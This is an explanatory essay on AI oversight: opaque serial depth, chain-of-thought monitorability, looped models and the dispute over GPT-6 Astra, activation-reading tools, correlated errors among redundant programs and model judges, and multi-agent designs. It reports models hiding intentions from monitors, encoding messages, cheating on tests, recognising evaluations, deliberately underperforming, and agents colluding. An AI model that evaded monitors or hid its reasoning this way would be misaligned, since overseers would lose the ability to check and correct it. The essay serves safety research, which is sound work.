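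A developer can check a model's opaque serial depth from its architecture, training plan and intended use. Running the same layers k times before each token multiplies this depth by k, and taking 1,000 latent steps multiplies it by 1,000. State-space models such as Mamba have only moderately greater depth than transformers, because a circuit can combine their updates in parallel.

A team of agents that communicate in text has no more opaque depth than one of its members, so the 1,200 agents on the message board would score no higher than a single agent, however long they worked together. That score correctly reflects what an overseer could read, but the incident showed that readable messages don't help if nobody in charge knows about them.

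Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma has high depth because the blends are not tokens. Sheffield and colleagues are stricter here than Engels and colleagues, who work for the company that made the model. But Redwood's rule is more lenient about ordinary text, since a chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning (training with rewards) turns it into gibberish.

Their reasons for this are that no one can know before training how legible the text will be, and that a rule requiring clean English might tempt companies to train for the appearance of it, which could make the text less honest. Both are good reasons if the purpose is to warn people about an architecture before anyone builds it. Tests like those on DiffusionGemma are more informative for deciding whether to trust a finished model.

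The numbers themselves depend on the method of counting. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one of their gates can do the work of several. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17).

For Gemma 3 1B, this comes to 26 × (44 + 15 + 17), or 1,976, and their detailed calculation gives 1,954. For the same model, Brown-Cohen's group calculated 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. Because the result depends on the method, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

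Ordinary scaling changes depth slowly. Among open models that write out their chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They estimate that if past trends continue, depth will grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. A tenfold jump would therefore almost certainly come from a change of architecture, which they want the measure to detect.

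Smaller differences in opaque serial depth are harder to interpret. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high partly because each of its 61 layers runs a long, repetitive procedure twice to normalise some values. Each run has a depth of about 100, which adds 12,200 to the total. Yet the procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

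### Capacity and use

A low upper bound is informative because it rules out long hidden computations. A high bound leaves them possible, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to reason in its activations or that training could easily teach it to. The hundred-step argument about neurons had the same limitation.

A model with a low bound on its opaque serial depth can still do a good deal of hidden work. By the formula in the section on transformers, a model with 62 layers, the same number as Gemma 3 27B, could in principle track five cups through 16,384 swaps without writing out any intermediate steps. Nobody has shown how many serial steps it takes to plan a theft or a deception, so no particular depth is known to be safe.

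The way models use their depth is also changing faster than the depth itself. Engels and colleagues cite studies from 2026 in which newer models increasingly combined several facts in a single pass and managed longer tasks without a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues consider testing such abilities directly, which would be closer to the real concern. But they prefer depth as a standard because a model may do badly through lack of effort or deliberate underperformance, and heavy training for the test may give it abilities it didn't have before.

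Loose bounds can also give the wrong impression of a design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have less depth than ordinary ones. The automatic calculator gave their example a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but the example had 28 layers and Gemma had 48. In later figures from Engels and colleagues, the Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model has a bound of 21,235, while the larger ordinary model has a bound of 13,750. The calculator may be overstating the mixture-of-experts figure, but the suggestion has little support until someone finds tighter bounds.

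### Whether the written reasoning is informative

Ordinary training can make written reasoning misleading without increasing opaque serial depth. If a developer rewards short chains of thought, the model may leave out steps that a monitor needs. Rewarding chains that look harmless could teach a model to stop mentioning its intentions while still acting on them. Korbak and colleagues warn that even training only the final answers to look good may affect the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both.

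Researchers therefore test monitorability directly. In 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues published a set of evaluations with three types of test. The first changes the prompt in a way that alters the model's behaviour, then checks whether a monitor can detect the effect from the model's reasoning. The second uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer, such as applying a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model took one of them. The third uses tasks where the result can show that the model cheated. For example, if the model's code passes the checks on an impossible programming task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

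DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as its sister model on these evaluations. But its answers spanned many blocks, which it writes in order like other models, so the result is weaker evidence about reasoning within a block. Its chains of thought were also shorter, which normally makes them less monitorable, so the comparison may understate how readable its reasoning is.

Scott Emmons and colleagues developed an easier check in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). A language model grades whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. The leading models of the time scored high. But a fluent, complete and dishonest account could also score high, so the check detects gibberish better than deception.

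Trying to make models evade a monitor is a more demanding test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that used tasks the models could do well only by writing out their reasoning. The models struggled to complete these tasks while hiding what they were doing. This is the best evidence that both claims in Korbak's argument were true of the models of that time. It doesn't extend to models trained to hide messages in ordinary text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that such training would eventually work.

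Rewording a model's chain of thought can reveal a private code, because a paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning but destroys most other signals. Results from such tests are mixed. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording moderately reduced performance in one study, partly because it removed expressions of doubt. They also cite Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, in which training a model on paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as training it on the original. If the model had relied heavily on a code, training on paraphrases should have worked much worse.

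The most recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The decline from GPT-5.6 Sol appears at most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Models may also have gained more control over their chain of thought. In a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons for optimism, one of which was that models struggle to suppress information even when told to. Forkast, a trade site, reports that OpenAI's score for how well a model can control its chain of thought rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. If those scores are right, Korbak's reason became much weaker within a year.

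Monitorability can fall because a model does more of its reasoning in its activations or because training has made its text less informative. A monitor would miss the same things either way, so separating the two causes would require comparing models that differ only in architecture or only in training. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence of this kind, which outsiders can't produce for models whose designs are secret.

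## Recurrent depth and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says that monitors can learn less from Astra's written reasoning than from that of its earlier models. At the start of September 2026, a news report suggested that this is because Astra runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. This technique, called recurrent depth or looping, increases a model's opaque serial depth, which is how much serial computation it can do between readable outputs. OpenAI has not published Astra's design, so the best evidence about looping comes from smaller models.

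### How a recurrent-depth model works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. It has only eight layers, and it produces a token in three stages:

1. Two input layers turn the text x into an internal representation, e = P(x).
2. The model fills a starting state, s_0, with random numbers. A block of four layers combines e with s_0 to give s_1, then e with s_1 to give s_2, and so on. Each loop computes s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)).
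3. After r loops, two output layers turn the last state into a probability for each possible next token, p = C(s_r).

With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

An old method for finding square roots works in a similar way. To find the square root of 2, it starts with any positive guess g and repeatedly replaces it with the average of g and 2/g. A first guess of 4 leads to 2.25, 1.57, 1.42 and 1.41, and a first guess of 1 approaches the same value. The rule never changes, but it needs the number 2 at every step, just as Huginn's block needs e in every loop.

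During training, the researchers varied the number of loops randomly, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with few loops or many. Their first two attempts failed. In one, the internal states for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops were no better than one.

### What more loops buy

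The table shows Huginn's scores, in per cent, on three multiple-choice tests where guessing scores 25.

| Benchmark | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.9 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.6 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

Most of the gain on the science tests came within eight loops, while the MMLU score was still improving at 32. Geiping and colleagues say that the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, is close to its peak at eight loops, but their table gives 45 per cent at eight loops and 65 at 32, so they may not have scored every row the same way.

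The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Huginn solved none of them with one loop and 35 to 42 per cent with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. But Huginn also wrote out its working on this test, so the score reflects both the loops and the written steps.

Huginn also beat a version that ran the block only once, scoring about 9 or 10 per cent on GSM8K against 2 after both had trained on 180 billion tokens. The two had the same number of weights and the same data, but the single-pass version used far less computing. Multiplying weights by training tokens gives a rough way to compare models at matched compute. Geiping and colleagues say that training Huginn took about as much computing as an ordinary model with 32 billion weights would need. Multiplying that by Huginn's 0.8 trillion tokens gives a figure close to that for OLMo 2, an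 ordinary model with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 scored 61 per cent on MMLU and 62 to 66 on GSM8K, roughly double Huginn's MMLU score and well above its GSM8K score. OLMo 2 had better training data, which makes the comparison unfair to Huginn, but the comparison gives no evidence that looping beats an ordinary design with the same compute.

Results from 2026 suggest that extra loops stop helping early. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a model improved with each loop up to four, then stayed level at five and six. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a finding that, among models of equal total depth, those with more recurrence do worse when each has its best model size and amount of data. It also cites evidence that looped models reason about as well as ordinary ones but memorise much less, which makes sense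 because a loop adds computation but no weights for storing facts.

Looped models are also harder to train, because each change to the shared weights affects every loop. *DeepLoop* (2026) proposes a correction that lowered the error at every tested loop count above one, but only in models about the size of the smaller versions of GPT-2. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each loop also slows the model by adding another full pass through the block for every token, and memory use grows in proportion to the number of loops because standard software stores separate attention data for each one. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to use few loops.

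### Loops and latent thoughts

Looping differs from COCONUT, which feeds a model's final state back in as a "thought" in place of a written token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) classifies looping as recurrence over layers and COCONUT as the generation of hidden tokens. This matters for oversight because a looped model must still produce a token after its last loop, while COCONUT can chain latent steps before producing any readable text.

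Two optional features of Huginn make this distinction less clear. The first starts each token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers, which saved one or two loops per token on average. But it also lets hidden computation continue from one token to the next, so 100 tokens at 32 loops each could form a chain of 3,200 loops.

The other feature saves memory by letting loops share storage. Suppose each token gets ten loops but only five storage slots. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, and when the model starts on the next token, its first loop reads the result of the previous token's sixth. Each new token can extend the hidden chain by about five loops, so over 100 tokens the chain could reach about 500 loops. A limit on loops per token therefore does not always limit opaque serial depth.

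### The claims of September 2026

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved Astra's performance but that Astra and similar models would reveal less of their "thinking". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis written the next day, says the article likened this technique to Geiping's and said OpenAI was limiting use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

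Several safety researchers were alarmed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", as Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*. Buck Shlegeris, Nathan Calvin and Bronson Schoen worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, and feared OpenAI had started a race towards increasingly recurrent models. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability, with proper technical specifications.

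Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons other than changes in architecture. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 paper on why such monitoring works, made similar statements.

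| Claim | Who made it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Astra runs some layers repeatedly | The Information | OpenAI has published no design |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | His word; GPT-4's depth is also secret |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor | OpenAI's system card | OpenAI's own tests |
| Looping made it harder to monitor | The Information; Pachocki denies it | No published test that changes only the loops |

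Kahn paraphrases OpenAI researchers as saying that the company had limited its use of looping, which comes close to confirming the first claim. But in the quoted remarks, Pachocki doesn't say whether Astra has loops, and his words would fit an ordinary model with more layers equally well. The analysis published after The Information's report gives the number of loops in Astra as three or four, but this is speculation based on Pachocki's statement. Pachocki promised to give more details of the architecture later.

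Some journalists were more certain than the evidence justified. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, stated as fact that Astra "does more thinking beyond human oversight". Kahn wrongly wrote that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Huginn, a looped model, produces a token after each set of loops and wrote out its working on GSM8K.

### What a factor of two rules out

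If Pachocki's statement is accurate and refers to depth between readable tokens, it rules out the hundreds of loops that people feared most. It also makes looping itself less important, because a 32-layer model that runs every layer twice has the same depth as an ordinary 64-layer model and can do no more hidden reasoning. It may be able to do less, because both passes must use the same weights.

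Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Astra might still have a "dial" for depth that OpenAI had set low. He asked whether OpenAI could increase the number of loops with little or no further training, whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning without written steps, and whether the design would make much greater depth natural in future models.

The public research gives some support to the worry that developers could simply turn up the number of loops. Huginn could run with 64 loops, twice its training average. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes a way to convert an ordinary trained model by looping the middle four of its 16 layers and training it further with an average of 4, 8 or 32 loops. A developer could therefore add depth without training a new model from scratch. But most of the results above suggest that extra loops soon bring too little benefit to justify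 the added computation, which would give developers little reason to use more. Those results come from models far smaller than Astra, and larger ones may behave differently.

It is also unclear what Pachocki was counting. If he meant the depth for a single token, and Astra's loops shared storage as Huginn's can, the hidden chain could be much longer than his figure. There is no evidence that Astra works this way. OpenAI could resolve this by saying whether any path carries information from later layers back to earlier ones without going through a written token.

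Researchers also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. Fabien Roger proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations between readable words. By his estimate, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so this limit would allow 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving thought the limit was far too high. Experts in circuit complexity had told him that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low, and he called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Irving's theoretical argument is stronger, since a few dozen layers are enough in principle to track five cups through a long series of swaps. But training may never find weights that do this.

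### Tests of reasoning without written steps

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far ahead models can plan when they have to answer at once. They used graphs in which several branches of equal length lead from one starting point. If the branches are A–B–C–D, A–E–F–G and A–H–I–J, and the model has to reach G, the correct first move is E, which the model can find only by tracing the path back from G through F. The researchers trained each model on branches of a single length and told it only whether its final answer was right.

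A small transformer discovered a method for branches of three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. The standard was lenient, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Models taught to write out the search solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

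This is good evidence that models don't easily discover long hidden plans from feedback on final answers, but weaker evidence that they couldn't learn them with different training. Models trained on five steps could handle up to eight, although training directly on six, seven or eight had failed. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones, as most real training data do. None of these experiments tested a looped model.

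An informal public test did include Astra. Its designer gave models random sequences of calculations, such as b = b − d followed by d = a + 1, and asked for the final value of one variable with written reasoning switched off. He checked that the models had used no reasoning tokens. The sequence length at which Astra solved half the problems was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. Because Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long, simple sequence without doing all the steps, he then made new versions from swaps and from operations that leave no such shortcut. Astra's lead fell to about three times.

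The test is decent evidence that Astra does more unwritten reasoning than earlier OpenAI models, which bears on Greenblatt's second question, but it is weak evidence for looping. The analysis of Astra's architecture cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task a model could do without written reasoning. If the same ratio applied here, a sevenfold gain over GPT-4 would take about 2.1 times as many layers, close to the factor of two that Pachocki gave. The ratio is uncertain and comes from different tasks, but the result doesn't contradict him. Better training could also explain part of the gain.

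The designer suspected that shared storage between loops might explain Astra's lead. But models normally read a prompt in parallel, with every position at the same loop, so the long chain described above would form mainly while a model writes. This test put the whole calculation in the prompt. Critics also pointed to a similar test that found far fewer steps, probably because it presented them in a less convenient order. The number of steps a model can manage therefore depends as much on the problems as on its depth.

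Astra also reaches a given accuracy with fewer written tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra does some of its reasoning without writing it down, but a larger ordinary model can also need fewer written steps because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less often. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar results. Whatever the reason for them, shorter chains give a monitor less to read.

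### Reading hidden reasoning from activations

Hidden reasoning would matter less if people could read it from a model's activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later, and averages this effect over a thousand texts. The lens can then convert a new set of activations into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

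Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) found that these representations work somewhat like the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for people. It compares them to a plan to go shopping, which people can report, unlike the processes that control their breathing. When the researchers suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, so it had been using the information there.

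The lens also found signs of bad intentions. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the test, and removing those representations sometimes revealed harmful behaviour. However, the lens lists words without showing how they relate, so "trick" could mean that a model is planning a deception or that it has noticed one. The basic lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its output is mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers.

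Looping also makes the Jacobian lens harder to use. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied it to Huginn and to Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times. They asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" and looked for the unspoken concept "Italy". A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops, but separate lenses for each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onward. In Huginn, each lens worked for only about two loops.

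An overseer who used the standard tool could therefore have concluded that most of Ouro's loops contained nothing of interest. Wang and Reid's correction is encouraging because it shows that looped models can be read. But they needed full access to each model's weights and knowledge of where its loops began and ended, and outsiders have neither for Astra.

Natural-language autoencoders produce sentences instead of single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A description received a higher reward if the reconstruction was closer to the original. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions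 contain much of the information but not all of it.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The autoencoder's description indicated that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse and altered the activations to match, the model switched to a mouse-related rhyme about half the time. This shows that the description had partly captured something the model used.

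The method has also revealed suspicions that a model didn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude knew it was being tested on 26 per cent of problems in a software benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. In a separate exercise, auditors had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. They succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 per cent without it.

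The main weakness is that the descriptions can be false. One wrongly described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". People can check such a claim against the text, but they have no similar way to check one about what the model intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other methods.

The method also takes too much computation to replace a chain-of-thought monitor. It generates hundreds of tokens for every set of activations it reads, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. A looped model would produce a new set of activations in each loop, so reading all of them would take several times as much computation.

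## Which evidence should decide the architecture of a safety-relevant system

A system that could do serious harm needs more than fully readable reasoning. It also needs something to catch its errors before they spread, components that don't fail together, and a way for people to stop it. Anyone choosing an architecture should start from these four properties, because a general preference for central or distributed designs doesn't show which of them a particular design has.

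The table lists the claimed benefit of each type of design and a measurement that would test the claim. The types overlap, since a serial agent usually also has central control.

| Property | Serial | Central | Distributed | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers can read the reasoning | One record, in order | One record of who did what | Short records, each easy to read | How often a monitor detects planted misbehaviour |
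| Something catches errors before they spread | A checker can inspect each step before the next | All results pass one checkpoint | Neighbours check one another | Share of planted errors that end in a harmful action |
| Components don't fail together | Nothing, if there is only one component | Workers can cover for one another, but not for the centre | No component is indispensable | Joint failures compared with the number expected by chance |
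| People can stop the system | It can halt between steps | One command to the centre halts everything | One part can halt while the rest continue | Time until the last action, and the state the system leaves behind |

Most of these measurements require interfering with the system, for instance by giving it a false sensor reading or disabling a component. Two designs may behave identically until something breaks, which is a practical form of model mimicry.

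Researchers seem to have studied how to stop AI agents safely less than how to protect them from attackers. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how people validate AI agents, classes "safe-stop or handoff mechanisms" as functional safety, along with methods such as hazard analysis. Of the 61 safety papers it covers, 23 deal with functional safety, 29 with security against attackers and 9 with both.

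Whether a system can stop safely also depends on what it controls. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. That works because a stationary train is usually safe. The Airbus A310 also ran two programs to control its flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the designers had to provide backup procedures for landing.

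### How a shared cause spoils a vote

Engineers often have several components do the same job and take the majority answer. Suppose three voters answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two voters are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each voter's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading sentence in the instructions, which makes all three wrong together 5 per cent of the time. Each voter is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall if it also makes its own mistakes on about 5.3 per cent of the remaining questions. The majority is then wrong with probability

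0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 per cent.

Voting still helps, but the error rate is twice what it would be if the voters were independent. Adding voters can't remove the errors that come from the shared cause. Nine voters with this shared cause would still produce a wrong majority just over 5 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for nine independent voters.

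### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write a program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. In the 1980s, people who calculated its reliability generally assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

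Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. If the programs failed independently, multiplying their 27 success rates would give the chance that none fails on a given test. Adding the chance that exactly one fails, then subtracting the total from 1, gives the chance that two or more fail together, about 126 in a million. Two or more programs actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

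Some of the shared mistakes concerned geometry. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Students can make the same mistakes without copying each other because some parts of a problem are difficult for most people.

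Knight and Leveson's experiment used one task and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing the study inaccurately.

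*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repetition of the experiment that supports the original result. AI coding agents using 23 different models wrote programs in three languages from the same specification. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many made the same error of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which can be smaller.

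Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across every possible group of three. Much of the gain probably comes from overruling one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times while the other 47 averaged only about 173. Voting did less to correct the shared mistake, and some groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

### Correlated errors among language models

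The same pattern appears when models answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

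When models make the same errors, it is harder for one to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. The panel had nine models from seven families, and its main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, then

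effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With a correlation of φ = 0.391, nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The three voters with a shared cause in the earlier example have a correlation of about 0.47, so they count as about 1.5 independent votes.

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. People disagreed about many items, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a different task, in which judges chose the better of two responses.

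Other studies agree:

- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from one model, the share was 24 per cent.
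- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

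These comparisons with the best model are a little unfair to voting, because we can tell which model is best only by checking the answers. A vote usually beats a typical member, so it is a sensible choice when nobody knows which model to trust. Most of the studies also used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the evidence so far suggests that their remaining mistakes will overlap more.

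Independence grows much more slowly than the number of agents, especially if they all run on one model. A check that relies on a different type of evidence, such as running a program or measuring a voltage, should help more. An average correlation can hide that benefit. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an extra check may be valuable mainly on the few questions where one vote can change the result, such as those split 5–4.

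### Many bounded services or one readable record

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of highly capable AI as many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, instead of the usual picture of a single mind with its own goals. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of one service that models the world, another that plans and a third that makes decisions. Together they can be very capable, though each pursues only a short-term goal. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* makes a similar case for structured workflows in place of autonomous agents.

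The best part of Drexler's case is that each component can do only a limited set of things. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that narrowing an agent's scope makes it more controllable but less general. An agent that reads insurance claims and has no access to payments can't make a fraudulent payment, even if its reasoning goes wrong. Ordinary software can also enforce rules such as "refunds above $50 require approval", and *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that enforcing such rules did not make agents less useful. But developers can restrict a single agent in the same way, so this evidence supports restricting agents more than it supports using many components.

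Critics doubt that the services would stay bounded. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Nick Bostrom and Gwern Branwen worry that people will have strong incentives to give specialised tools more general abilities. The review adds that a system of tools might behave like an agent even if none of its parts does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts that people might operate narrow agents safely, but warns that the agents could collude. The Hugging Face incident supports the concern about collusion, since the agents involved were supposed to work alone.

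Other researchers expect AI agents to work in networks and want to make those networks safer. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the dangers into conflict, collusion and failures to coordinate. That year, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that general AI might first appear as a group of agents with complementary skills. They proposed confining such agents to controlled markets with audits, reputations and human oversight.

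This proposal rightly treats the group as the thing to make safe, but it is supported mostly by argument. Its design also comes from an organisational ideal. Markets may coordinate people well, but that is not evidence that people could stop a market of AI agents or that the agents would fail independently.

Korbak and colleagues argue that long reasoning has to pass through written text, and the case for a single system with one readable record follows from this. A monitor can follow a whole task in one place, no information gets lost between agents, and the system has no other agents to collude with. But it also has no other agent to catch its mistakes, and one misleading input can spoil everything it does. Its record may also become less informative, as OpenAI reports for Astra.

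The two positions are partly compatible. A single agent could plan in one readable chain of thought while ordinary software limits its permissions. This would keep the bounds Drexler proposes without the many components.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Bounds known before training should count most in choosing an architecture, because they hold for every input, including those nobody thought to test. Examples include a limit on opaque serial depth and a fixed limit on permissions, though each covers only one property.

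In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are finite, the question can be answered in principle, but doing so can take an impractical amount of computing. Their argument rules out a universal safety checker but leaves room for proofs about a particular, heavily restricted system.

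Matched-compute experiments come second because they change only the architecture, so they can show that the architecture caused a difference. Their results are averages over certain tasks and may not carry over to others, as Kim, Gu and colleagues found with finance and crafting tasks.

Tests on the deployed system rank third for choosing between architectures, because they can't show which part of the system produced the result. They would rank first for deciding whether to switch on a finished system, because they include its real prompts, permissions and connections. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with that failure rate would pass them all only about 5 per cent of the time. For a thousand tests, that limit is about 0.3 per cent.

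That is not nearly enough for the most critical systems. Showing in this way that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that redundant programs don't solve this problem. We can multiply the programs' failure rates only if the programs fail independently, and experiments can't establish independence at such low rates either.

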